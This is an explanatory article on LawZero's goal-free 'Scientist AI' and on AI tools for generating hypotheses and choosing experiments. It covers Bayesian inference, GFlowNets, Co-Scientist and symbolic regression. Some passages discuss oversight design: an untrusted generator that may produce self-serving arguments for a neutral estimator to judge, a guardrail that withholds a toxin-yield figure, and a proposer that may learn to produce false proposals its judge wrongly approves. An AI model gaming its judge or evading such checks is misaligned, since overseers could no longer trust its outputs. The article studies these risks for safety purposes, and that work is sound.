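# Generating hypotheses and choosing experiments with goal-free scientific AI

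## What a goal-free predictor is and how it would take part in research

A goal-free predictor is an AI system that estimates how probable statements are and does not aim for its answers to have any particular effect. Given the statement "this drug will shrink this tumour", it returns a number between 0 and 1. It does not recommend or order the drug, and its training does not reward it if the patient recovers. Some researchers hope that such systems could speed up biology, chemistry and materials science without the dangers they see in AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals.

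The Scientist AI is a design for such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the original version. Yoshua Bengio now develops it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In mid-2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the design more formal and rearranged its parts. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI*, an essay for general readers, that LawZero is still building the system and has much left to do.

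The Scientist AI would run no experiments, which makes it nearly the opposite of the similarly named AI Scientist. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from a research idea to a finished manuscript on its own. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference in 2025.

### Weighing rival theories

The Scientist AI is based on Bayesian inference, a method for assigning probabilities to competing explanations and updating them as evidence arrives. This method needs four quantities, which an invented example with two theories can illustrate.

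Suppose a new compound stops a bacterium from growing. On theory A, the compound blocks an enzyme the cell needs. On theory B, it makes holes in the cell's membrane.

The *prior* is the probability of each theory before anyone looks at the data. In the Scientist AI, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. If theories A and B are the only candidates and B needs one bit more than A, then A starts at 2/3 and B at 1/3.

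The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if a given theory is true. The biologists add a dye and find that it has leaked into the cells. Dying cells leak a little whatever is killing them, so the likelihood of this result is, say, 0.3 under theory A, compared with 0.6 under theory B.

Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 for theory A (2/3 × 0.3) and 0.2 for theory B (1/3 × 0.6). Rescaling the two products to add up to 1 gives 1/2 for each theory. This is the *posterior over theories*, the probability of each theory given the data. Theory B fitted the result better and theory A was simpler, and here the two advantages cancel out.

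The *posterior predictive* is the probability of some further result, averaged over the theories in proportion to their posteriors. The biologists could test a strain of the bacterium that makes far more of the enzyme than usual. On theory A the extra enzyme should soak up the compound, and the strain should grow with probability 0.9. On theory B the extra enzyme is no help, and the probability of growth is 0.1. The average is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5. In general terms:

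P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

P(result | data) = Σ P(result | theory) × P(theory | data)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the sum Σ runs over all the theories.

The answer is 0.5 because the biologists do not know which theory is right, although neither theory itself gives even odds of growth. A system that committed to one theory would answer 0.9 or 0.1, with more confidence than the data support. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary ways of training neural networks allow this, because a network that assigns all its probability to one of several equally good explanations scores as well in training as a network that spreads its probability across them. The difference matters most when one of the explanations implies that an action is harmful and the other does not.

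Nobody can list every candidate theory for a real scientific problem and do the sum, so the design trains neural networks to approximate the answer. In 2025 its designers conceded that the methods they had in mind had worked only on theories from particular domains, short enough for networks much smaller than those of the leading AI models, and had not yet been shown to scale further. In the 2026 paper, "honest" means only that a predictor reports its best approximation of the posterior, regardless of the consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the prior is bad, the data are thin or none of the candidate theories is true.

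### The parts of the Scientist AI

The 2025 version has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that explain the data, each with its probability, and an *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues explain the split with the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large neural network to play well. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but working out from them how a molecule behaves takes a lot of computation. They infer that a modest amount of real data could be enough to determine the theories. The world model could then generate as much artificial data as the inference machine needs to train.

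The 2026 version has a Predictor, an Explainer, a Scaffold and a Guardrail.

The Predictor is the goal-free part. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is a probability of 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of which words come next, so a false sentence can be very probable. To separate truth from wording, LawZero would sort the training data before training the Predictor on it, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. A journal article reporting that a compound kills bacteria would enter as "these authors reported that the compound kills bacteria", and the Predictor would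 have to infer the probability that it does. The Predictor could therefore assign a low probability to a scientific consensus. So far Bengio and colleagues have only listed requirements for contextualization and have not finished an algorithm for it.

The Explainer proposes statements that might help to answer a question. It could offer a sketch of a proof for a mathematical conjecture, or "the compound binds to the enzyme" for the question about the bacterium. The Predictor then assigns a probability to each statement, and the system averages over several sets of proposals. Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts a generator and an estimator, and they require strict neutrality only of the estimator. They reason that the generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator judges each one. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer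 science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

The Scaffold is ordinary, inspectable code. It sends questions to the Predictor, calls other tools when needed, and decides what to do with the answers using criteria that people wrote and can audit.

The Guardrail is the Predictor used to estimate how probable a designated harm is if the Scaffold releases an answer and if it does not. If the difference reaches a set threshold, the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the answer. In LawZero's toy case, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but the Guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm. That risk is far too high, so the Scaffold withholds the figure.

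### Agency in three parts

The safety claims for this design depend on what makes something an agent. Bengio and colleagues, building on work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, split agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees.

Affordances are the actions a system can take. A bathroom scale can only display a weight. A chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

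A goal-directed system favours some outcomes in the world over others and selects its outputs accordingly. The paper defines this as a break in symmetry, where the system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to classify images by fitting probabilities to examples has no such preference. It acquires one if its designers make one class of image count double, so under this definition a small change to a scoring rule is enough to create a goal. A language model trained purely to model human text has no goal either, but a programmer can easily give it one by writing the goal into the prompt and adding code that carries out the model's replies.

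Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. It is the one the Scientist AI is meant to have in abundance.

The 2025 paper claims that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers it describes, and that removing any one would deal with most risks of losing control. The later essay by Fornasiere and colleagues is more guarded, saying that removing one "substantially reduces the associated risks". The design targets two of the three. The Predictor can only output probabilities, which limits its affordances. It is also meant to be kept from becoming goal-directed, chiefly through consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of its answers are never used to change or select it.

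Bengio and colleagues state that a whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor inside it is not, for instance when the Scaffold also calls on an untrusted agent. A user could even build an agent out of the Predictor alone by repeatedly asking what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The formal safety argument does not extend to agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. LawZero is researching such systems, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

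### The research cycle and its choices

Bengio and colleagues describe science as a loop in which researchers form competing theories to explain their data, run an experiment that could tell the theories apart, add the result to the data, and repeat. In their proposal, the Scientist AI supplies the distribution over theories. A separate trained generator proposes experiments, favouring those likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true, and a guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical experiments. Humans then run or simulate the experiment. Bengio and colleagues use this example to illustrate why research may not need agentic AI.

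The bacterium example shows what makes an experiment informative. Doubling the dose of the compound should stop growth under both theories, with a probability of, say, 0.95. The Predictor can forecast this result confidently, which makes the experiment nearly useless here, because the theories stay at 1/2 each whatever happens. For the strain with extra enzyme, the Predictor gives growth a probability of only 0.5. If that strain grows, the probability of theory A rises to 0.9, and if it does not, it falls to 0.1. A biologist who wants to know how the compound works should run this second experiment.

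Someone or something makes a choice at every step of this loop. The table compares the 2025 cycle with the parts of the 2026 design.

| Step | The choice | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling data | Which sources to include, and which records count as fact | People, and software that follows their rules |
| Setting up the inference | The language for stating theories, and the prior | The designers |
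| Forming theories | Which explanations to consider | The Explainer; the Predictor then computes their probabilities |
| Selecting an experiment | Which design (the full specification of an experiment) to put forward | The experiment generator, under a criterion that people gave it |
| Screening | What counts as harm, and how much risk is acceptable | The designers; the Guardrail applies their threshold |
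| Running the experiment | Whether to go ahead, in the laboratory or in simulation | Human researchers |
| Judging the result | Whether the explanation is now good enough | Human researchers |

The Predictor's own entry in the table involves almost no choice. For any well-posed question, its training has a single correct answer, determined by the prior and the data, which the Predictor is supposed to approximate. This is deliberate, because a system free to pick among several equally correct answers could pick the one whose effects it preferred.

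Other proposals divide the work between scientists and AI differently. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, leaves the choice of experiment to scientists and has the AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. At the other end of the range, ARIA, a British research funding agency, has begun experimenting with reasoning systems coupled to automated laboratories. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how these systems generate a hypothesis, design and run the experiment, process the results and start again. Even in these systems, humans still curate the data, adjust the models' settings and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation, as Hector Zenil and colleagues point out in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed loop*.

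Choosing an experiment is awkward for a goal-free design because a predictor has no preference among outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories fit the past equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and does not look for an experiment to separate them. They add that it has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and no channel through which a user could give it one. Yet the biologist picks the strain with extra enzyme over the double dose because of what the result will achieve, and in the 2025 cycle software makes the same choice for the same reason. How much goal-directedness and autonomy does a working research pipeline need, then, and in which parts?

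## How a predictor generates hypotheses

A predictor can evaluate a hypothesis only after it has been stated in words or symbols. AI researchers have separated generating hypotheses from evaluating them since 1965, when work began on DENDRAL, a program that identified molecules from their mass spectra. DENDRAL generated candidate structures, compared each with the spectrum and eliminated those that didn't match (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*).

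DENDRAL followed explicit rules to generate hypotheses. The plans for the Scientist AI describe two newer methods. In the first, a neural network builds hypotheses piece by piece and produces each one with a frequency proportional to its score. In the second, a language model proposes hypotheses in words and a separate estimator evaluates them.

### Sampling in proportion to a score

Nobody can compute the posterior over hypotheses exactly for a real scientific problem, because that requires summing over every candidate hypothesis. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, avoids this sum. Training adjusts the network until its chance of producing each hypothesis is proportional to a score that people specify. If the score is prior times likelihood, a fully trained GFlowNet draws hypotheses from the posterior.

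In the earlier example, the compound that stops a bacterium from growing may block the enzyme (theory A), make holes in the membrane (theory B) or do both. The network starts from an empty hypothesis and adds one mechanism at a time, and after each addition it either stops or continues. Suppose A and B each score 2, and the combination scores 1 because it takes longer to write down. The scores add up to 5, so the network should produce A two-fifths of the time, B two-fifths and the combination one-fifth.

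In *Trajectory balance*, Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) compare this process to water running through pipes. Five units of water enter at the empty hypothesis, and 2.5 flow to each single mechanism, A and B. At each mechanism, 2 units leave as a finished theory and 0.5 continue to the combination, which therefore receives 1 unit, equal to its score. The network chooses its next step in the same proportions as the water divides, so after adding one mechanism it stops with probability 0.8 and adds the other with probability 0.2.

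The network does not know these flows at the start. It learns them from a condition called trajectory balance, which has to hold along every complete path from the empty hypothesis to a finished hypothesis x:

Z × P_F(path) = R(x) × P_B(path, given x)

Z is the total flow, here 5, and R(x) is the score of x. P_F is the product of the probabilities of the steps the network takes to reach x. P_B is the product of the probabilities of the same steps in reverse, so it gives the probability that this route led to x. On the path that adds A and then B, the left side is 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The right side is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, because the combination is equally likely to have come from either order. If the condition left out P_B, the network would produce the combination too often because two paths lead to it.

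In training, the network generates a path, and the training program calculates the loss by squaring the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. The loss is zero when the sides are equal. If the network added the second mechanism with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, the left side would be twice the right and the loss would be (ln 2)², or about 0.48. The program then adjusts the network and its running estimate of Z to reduce the loss. Whitammer and colleagues prove that a network with zero loss on every complete path samples exactly in proportion to the score.

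A system that maximises its score can produce theory A every time and never produce theory B without lowering its score, because both theories score 2. A GFlowNet that did this would have a large loss on the path to B. This difference matters for the next step of the research cycle, because a biologist who has only theory A has no reason to run the experiment that would distinguish A from B, which is to grow the strain with extra enzyme.

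Whitammer and colleagues measured the effect on short proteins, called peptides, that kill microbes. They trained a classifier on 6,438 peptides known to kill microbes and 9,522 others, then scored each new sequence by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it would kill microbes. They generated 2,048 sequences with each method and kept the best 100. The GFlowNet's best sequences had an average score of 0.85 and differed from one another by an average of 18.4 edits. Those from soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, had an average score of 0.80 and differed by an average of 8.4 edits. The GFlowNet's sequences were thus more varied and no lower in quality, at least as the classifier measured it.

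The proof holds only if training covers all valid paths, as *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) points out. This is hard to achieve in practice, and a network that has never encountered a good theory may give it almost no probability. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. It would then not overlook a known theory, but it might not find a better one.

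GFlowNets can build any object that comes in pieces, including formulas and, as in *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), causal graphs. Their purpose depends on the score used to train them. If the score is prior times likelihood, they favour theories that fit the data, whatever those theories imply about the future. Whitammer and colleagues also used predicted binding to a protein as the score, and the same training produced a generator of candidate drugs.

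### A proposer and a judge

A language model can propose hypotheses that nobody has broken down into pieces. Bengio and colleagues think language models may be good at this because people write so much about causes and explanations. People also write a lot that is false or self-serving, so a model trained on their writing needs a judge to evaluate its hypotheses.

In the Scientist AI, the Explainer picks out a few statements worth considering from a space too large to search, and the Predictor assigns every probability. The 2026 design uses the Explainer to save computation, and Bengio and colleagues state that it is not an independent source of truth. If the Explainer outputs the statement that the compound works by magnetism, the Predictor should give it a probability near zero, so the statement hardly affects the answer. A misleading argument should fail too, because the Predictor assigns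 probabilities to its steps as well as its conclusion, and training penalises sets of probabilities that contradict one another.

Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a colleague can verify in a week.

A judge gives less protection against what the proposer leaves out. Suppose the Explainer never mentions holes in the membrane. A judge that only ranks proposals against each other would put the enzyme theory first, and the biologist would have no sign that a rival was missing. A judge that estimates probabilities would still give the enzyme theory 1/2, so the biologist would know that half of the probability lies elsewhere. The 2026 design also has a rule against some omissions. For every claim made by a source in the data, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the statements it considers.

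The judge's mistakes matter more as the number of proposals grows. Suppose ten of 10,000 proposals are true, and the judge approves all ten but also one in every thousand false proposals. It will approve about ten false ones, so about half of the approved hypotheses will be wrong. If developers train the proposer to produce proposals that the judge approves, it may learn to produce false proposals that the judge mistakenly approves. The judge therefore needs to be more accurate when the proposer is less trustworthy.

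### Proposals tested in the laboratory

The best-known systems that generate hypotheses today lack such an independent judge. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that all run on the language model Gemini. One agent generates hypotheses, another reviews them with the help of web search, and others rank them in a tournament and rewrite them. The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose with more computing time, but they came from the same model that generated the hypotheses.

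Experts were less impressed. They ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

Laboratory tests are more informative. Google's researchers had Co-Scientist look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs and then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates, and five drugs were tested in the laboratory. Three of them, all of which already had some supporting evidence, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The other two had little or no effect.

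In a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three proposals, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the viability of the leukaemia cell line KG-1a at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a line of non-cancerous cells. A drug needs a gap like this to kill a cancer and spare healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, well above the figure for the non-cancerous cells, so KIRA6 looks selective for one kind of leukaemia cell rather than for the disease in general.

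Co-Scientist also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Experts selected three, and drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in miniature livers grown from human cells. In all these tests, people narrowed the list before the experiments, so the success rates measure the system and its expert users together.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests asking which level of claim a validation supports. The leukaemia experiments support the claim that KIRA6 slows the growth of certain cells in a dish. Whether KIRA6 would help a patient also depends on how the body absorbs and breaks it down and on what else it affects, as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge.

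Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of the cycle. It searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and experiments, analyses the results and updates its hypotheses, while people do the laboratory work. Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed treating the disease by helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and the experiments it proposed led to ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use. Human analysts confirmed the conclusions of Robin's data-analysis agent using the same raw data, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Nature Asia reports that ripasudil still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials for this disease.

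A generator can be useful even if most of its proposals fail. In protein design, each design amounts to a hypothesis that a particular sequence will bind a particular target. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test 26 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. Such a generator is very useful where tests are cheap, but would be much less useful if each test were a clinical trial.

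### Research ideas before and after the work

None of these tests compared the AI's proposals with ones that people had made for the same purpose. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, made this comparison in natural language processing. For the study, 49 researchers wrote up ideas for projects, and a language model generated ideas on the same topics. A second group, of 79 researchers, reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel (about 5.6 out of 10, against 4.8 for the human ideas) and slightly less feasible.

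The model also repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct. Training a GFlowNet discourages this kind of repetition, unlike asking a language model the same question thousands of times.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out the projects. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from a person or the model, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers again did not know the source of the ideas. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

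Readers can see whether a proposed method worked only once the paper is finished. The reviewers who preferred the model's ideas at the proposal stage were experts in the field, so the results are a reason for caution about judges as well as proposers. Both studies covered a single discipline and used a model from 2024, so they provide little evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. But whatever the model's age, a plausible proposal may not lead to a successful project, and an AI judge that scores proposals before any experiment faces the same difficulty.

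### Revising a hypothesis after a test

An experiment is of little use if the system ignores its result. Ríos-García and colleagues looked for this problem in more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks from eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating it and watching for colour changes. The sample was limited, so the agent had to choose tests that would distinguish between the candidates.

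The researchers then used a language model to label the steps of a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, updates and so on. On 25 of the runs, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time. The table shows how common the main patterns were.

| Pattern in the agent's reasoning | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Obtained evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
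| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% figure is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News explains in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* It is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mainly required following a known procedure, where skipping a result may do little harm. It was 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, where ignoring evidence is more worrying.

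Better code around the model did not solve the problem. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the choice between two common kinds of agent software. The researchers also gave agents the first steps of a successful run. This helped with procedural tasks, but on hypothesis-driven tasks agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The three models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

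Software can at least show how an agent revises its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that used an ordinary planning method and moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating how the evidence had changed its beliefs. When a protocol required the agent to link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, it produced a complete record for each hypothesis. But the agent still assigned the beliefs itself, so a reader can trace how it reached a verdict without knowing whether the verdict was right.

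These findings are a reason to take revision away from the proposer. In the bacterium example, if the strain with extra enzyme fails to grow, the probability of theory A must fall from 1/2 to 0.1, and the proposer can't change that. The Predictor would give the new probability if a user of the Scientist AI included the result in the question, or if LawZero added it to the data for the next round of training. A neural network that only approximates the posterior might still underweight the result. But because it outputs a number, a biologist could ask the question with and without the result and check whether the probability changes as much as it should.

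### Telling a new hypothesis from a remembered one

Language models are trained on much of the published literature, so a good hypothesis from one may already be in its training data. The simplest check is to search for earlier publications. Co-Scientist does this itself. Its review of its KIRA6 proposal found that other researchers had already tried to treat this leukaemia through the same target, but not with this drug, and it rated the proposal's novelty as moderate. A search can miss an earlier paper that expresses the same idea in different terms.

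A stronger test uses an unpublished discovery. Microbiologists had discovered how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between different species of bacteria. Before publishing, they gave Co-Scientist some brief background and asked it to explain the spread. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria, which matched their main finding. The system could not have copied the answer from a published report, but it may have put the answer together from published parts, as human scientists often do. The researchers had also already found a question with an interesting answer.

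Developers could run this kind of test on a larger scale by training a model only on documents from before a certain date and asking it about later discoveries. The Scientist AI's data would suit this because contextualization attaches a source and date to every claim. Contextualization would also let users ask separately how likely it is that someone has already proposed a hypothesis and how likely it is that the hypothesis is true. A scientist looking for new ideas would want the first probability to be low and the second to be reasonably high.

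Even a complete record of publications would omit most failures, because scientists seldom publish them. A hypothesis may be missing from the literature because nobody has thought of it, or because several laboratories tested it and it failed. The papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for better access to negative and unpublished results, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

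## Finding equations that people can read

Some hypotheses can be written as equations. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of data. It matters to the case for the Scientist AI because people can read the formulas it finds. Bengio and colleagues say people must be able to understand why the system gives an answer, which they treat as a core safety requirement. They expect the system's theories to be readable because its prior favours short ones.

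Kepler's third law is a good example of an equation that people can read. It relates a planet's distance from the Sun, a, to the time it takes to orbit, T. If a is in multiples of the Earth's distance and T is in years, the law is T = a × √a. Jupiter is 5.203 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.203 × 2.281 = 11.87 Earth years. It actually lasts 11.86.

### Searching for a formula

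A program stores a formula as a tree. The tree for Kepler's law has × at the top, with *a* on one branch and √ on the other, and a second *a* below the √. Eight symbols can form 4,096 strings of length four, but more than a billion billion of length 20. No program can try them all, so each method needs a way to choose which ones to try.

PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer, uses genetic search. It starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit well and alters them. A mutation changes one symbol, and a crossover moves a branch from one formula to another. If c × a (where c is a constant) and √a are both in the population, replacing c with √a gives √a × a, which is Kepler's law. PySR then simplifies each formula and adjusts its constants. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) calls this cycle "evolve-simplify-optimize". Without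 adjusting the constants, PySR might discard a formula with the right form because its constant was wrong. PySR returns the best formula it found at each level of complexity.

SINDy, by Steven Brunton and colleagues, avoids this open-ended search. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a sparse regression over a chosen set of terms. Suppose a biologist measures a population x of bacteria over time and supplies the terms x, x² and x³. SINDy looks for the combination that best matches the population's rate of growth, while forcing as many coefficients as possible to zero. It might return 0.8x − 0.04x², so growth stops when x reaches 20. This is fast, but SINDy can't find a term missing from the list. Given only whole powers of a, it could not express T = a × √a, although it could find the same law as T² = a³ if someone squared the periods first.

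Language models can propose formulas using subject knowledge from their training. In LLM-SR, a model turns a description of the variables into a formula, written as a short computer program with blanks for the constants. Ordinary software fills in the constants and measures the fit, and the model uses the best attempts so far to write new ones. A language model asked about planets and their periods would probably produce Kepler's law from memory, which is useful to an astronomer but makes such systems hard to test.

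### Trading fit against length

A long enough formula can fit any data, so the program needs a score that also counts length. One such score is the *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down the formula and then the data with the formula's help. A good formula makes the data cheap to write, because only its errors remain to be recorded. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, derive an approximation from the rules of probability. In bits, it is:

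description length = F + ½(k + 1) log₂ N + ½N log₂ E + a constant

F is the description length of the formula itself, k is the number of adjustable constants in it, N is the number of data points and E is the mean squared error. The second term penalises adjustable constants because a formula with many of them may fit well at one setting of their values but badly at most others, and the derivation takes all the settings into account. The final constant term is the same for every formula.

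The table applies this score to the six planets known to Kepler. Choosing one of eight symbols takes three bits, so each symbol adds three bits to F. The totals include the bits needed to record each period to the nearest thousandth of a year.

| Formula for T | Typical error | Formula | Constants | Errors | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ + c₂ × a | 477 days | 15 | 4 | 74 | 93 |
| c₁ + a × (c₂ + c₃ × a) | 43 days | 27 | 5 | 54 | 86 |
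| a × √a | 1 day | 12 | 1 | 22 | 35 |

The straight line is short but gives Mercury a negative year. The quadratic fits much better, but its extra length cancels more than half of that gain. Kepler's law is the shortest of the three and also fits best. Each extra bit halves a formula's probability, so Kepler's law, with a 51-bit lead over the quadratic, is about two quadrillion times as probable. The approximation needs more data points than constants. A polynomial with six constants would pass through all six planets exactly, and the approximation would then require the logarithm of zero.

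### A posterior over formulas

The Bayesian machine scientist, a program by Roger Guimerà and colleagues, treats each formula as a theory and uses this score to sample from the posterior over formulas. It starts from one formula and proposes a small change, such as adding a term or replacing a branch. It always accepts a change that shortens the description, and it accepts one that lengthens the description by d bits with probability 2⁻ᵈ. After enough steps, the share of time it spends on each formula approximates that formula's posterior probability. The program can then average its predictions over many formulas. Its prior reflects how often each operation appears in a collection of existing formulas, which is more realistic than assigning three bits to every symbol.

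Bengio and colleagues favour GFlowNets, which also sample theories, but with a trained network. They argue that step-by-step samplers like the one above can be very slow and can fail to move between good theories that are far apart.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared the Bayesian machine scientist with PySR on data made of a constant value, 31, plus random noise. They used 10, 100 or 1,000 data points and four levels of noise. The Bayesian machine scientist identified the constant every time, while PySR, on its default settings, always returned a more complex formula. PySR selects the formula on its list where added complexity improves accuracy the most, so it can't select the simplest one, which has no simpler formula to improve on. Guimerà helped create the Bayesian machine scientist, and PySR users can choose a formula from the list by hand. Even so, the default settings make PySR a poor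 source of hypotheses for a laboratory, because it returns a pattern even when the data contain none.

### When no method can find the formula

If the measurements are noisy enough, even the best method fails. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, compared the description length of the true formula with that of a trivial one, such as a constant. Noise hides the pattern that the true formula would explain. At some level the trivial formula gives the shorter description, and anyone who has only the data should then prefer it. For large datasets, this happens when the standard deviation of the noise reaches about

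√( V × N / (2D + (k − 1) ln N) )

V is the variance of the true formula's values over the range measured. D is how much longer the true formula is to write than the trivial one, in units of about 1.44 bits. If V = 1, D = 10 and k = 2, the noise limit is about 2.0 for 100 data points and 3.9 for 400. So with four times as much data, the formula can be found despite about twice as much noise, and with enough data it can be found at any fixed noise level.

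The limit is an upper bound, because a third formula may beat the true one at a lower noise level. In one test with 100 data points, the true formula was always the most probable at low noise. It lost on some datasets once the noise reached about 0.6, and on nearly all of them above 2.

Near the limit, many different formulas describe the data about equally well. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that this seems to be the norm in real datasets. Background knowledge can help to choose between the formulas, and so can measurements for which they predict different results.

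Well above the limit, predictions are still about as accurate as the noise allows, even though the formula is wrong. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a system has found the right law.

### Newton's law, found and missed

Two studies of gravity show how much a system's results depend on what researchers build into it. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of data on 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They first trained a neural network to predict each body's acceleration. The network computed a force between every pair of bodies, added up the forces on each body and divided the total by a learned number that served as the body's mass.

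PySR then searched for a formula to replace the part of the network that computed the forces. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation, in which force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. This formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers put it into the network and retrained the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

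Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the system, assumed that direction in space makes no difference, and chose units and coordinates that made learning easier. They state that the rediscovery was possible only with such assumptions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) left out these assumptions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect score).

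The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, and used PySR to find a formula for its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on one mass and not on distance. As a check on PySR, they repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and PySR found Newton's law in all five samples.

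Missing information about mass probably doesn't explain the transformer's wrong formula. The orbit of a light planet does reveal almost nothing about the planet's own mass, and Lemos and colleagues had the same difficulty with Mercury and Venus, which have no moons to show their pull. But Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two true force values from each test system, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the resulting formula was again wrong.

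They ran a smaller test on the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's orbit and the force at ten of 450 moments, without being told that these numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newer language models may do better, but that wouldn't change the result for the transformer, which shows that a network can predict a system almost perfectly without using the law that governs it. The method can't identify what the network uses instead, because researchers have to specify a law to test for.

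Accurate probabilities would therefore not prove that the Scientist AI's Predictor relies on a theory people would recognise. Its designers would need to examine the theories separately.

### Tests that guard against memory

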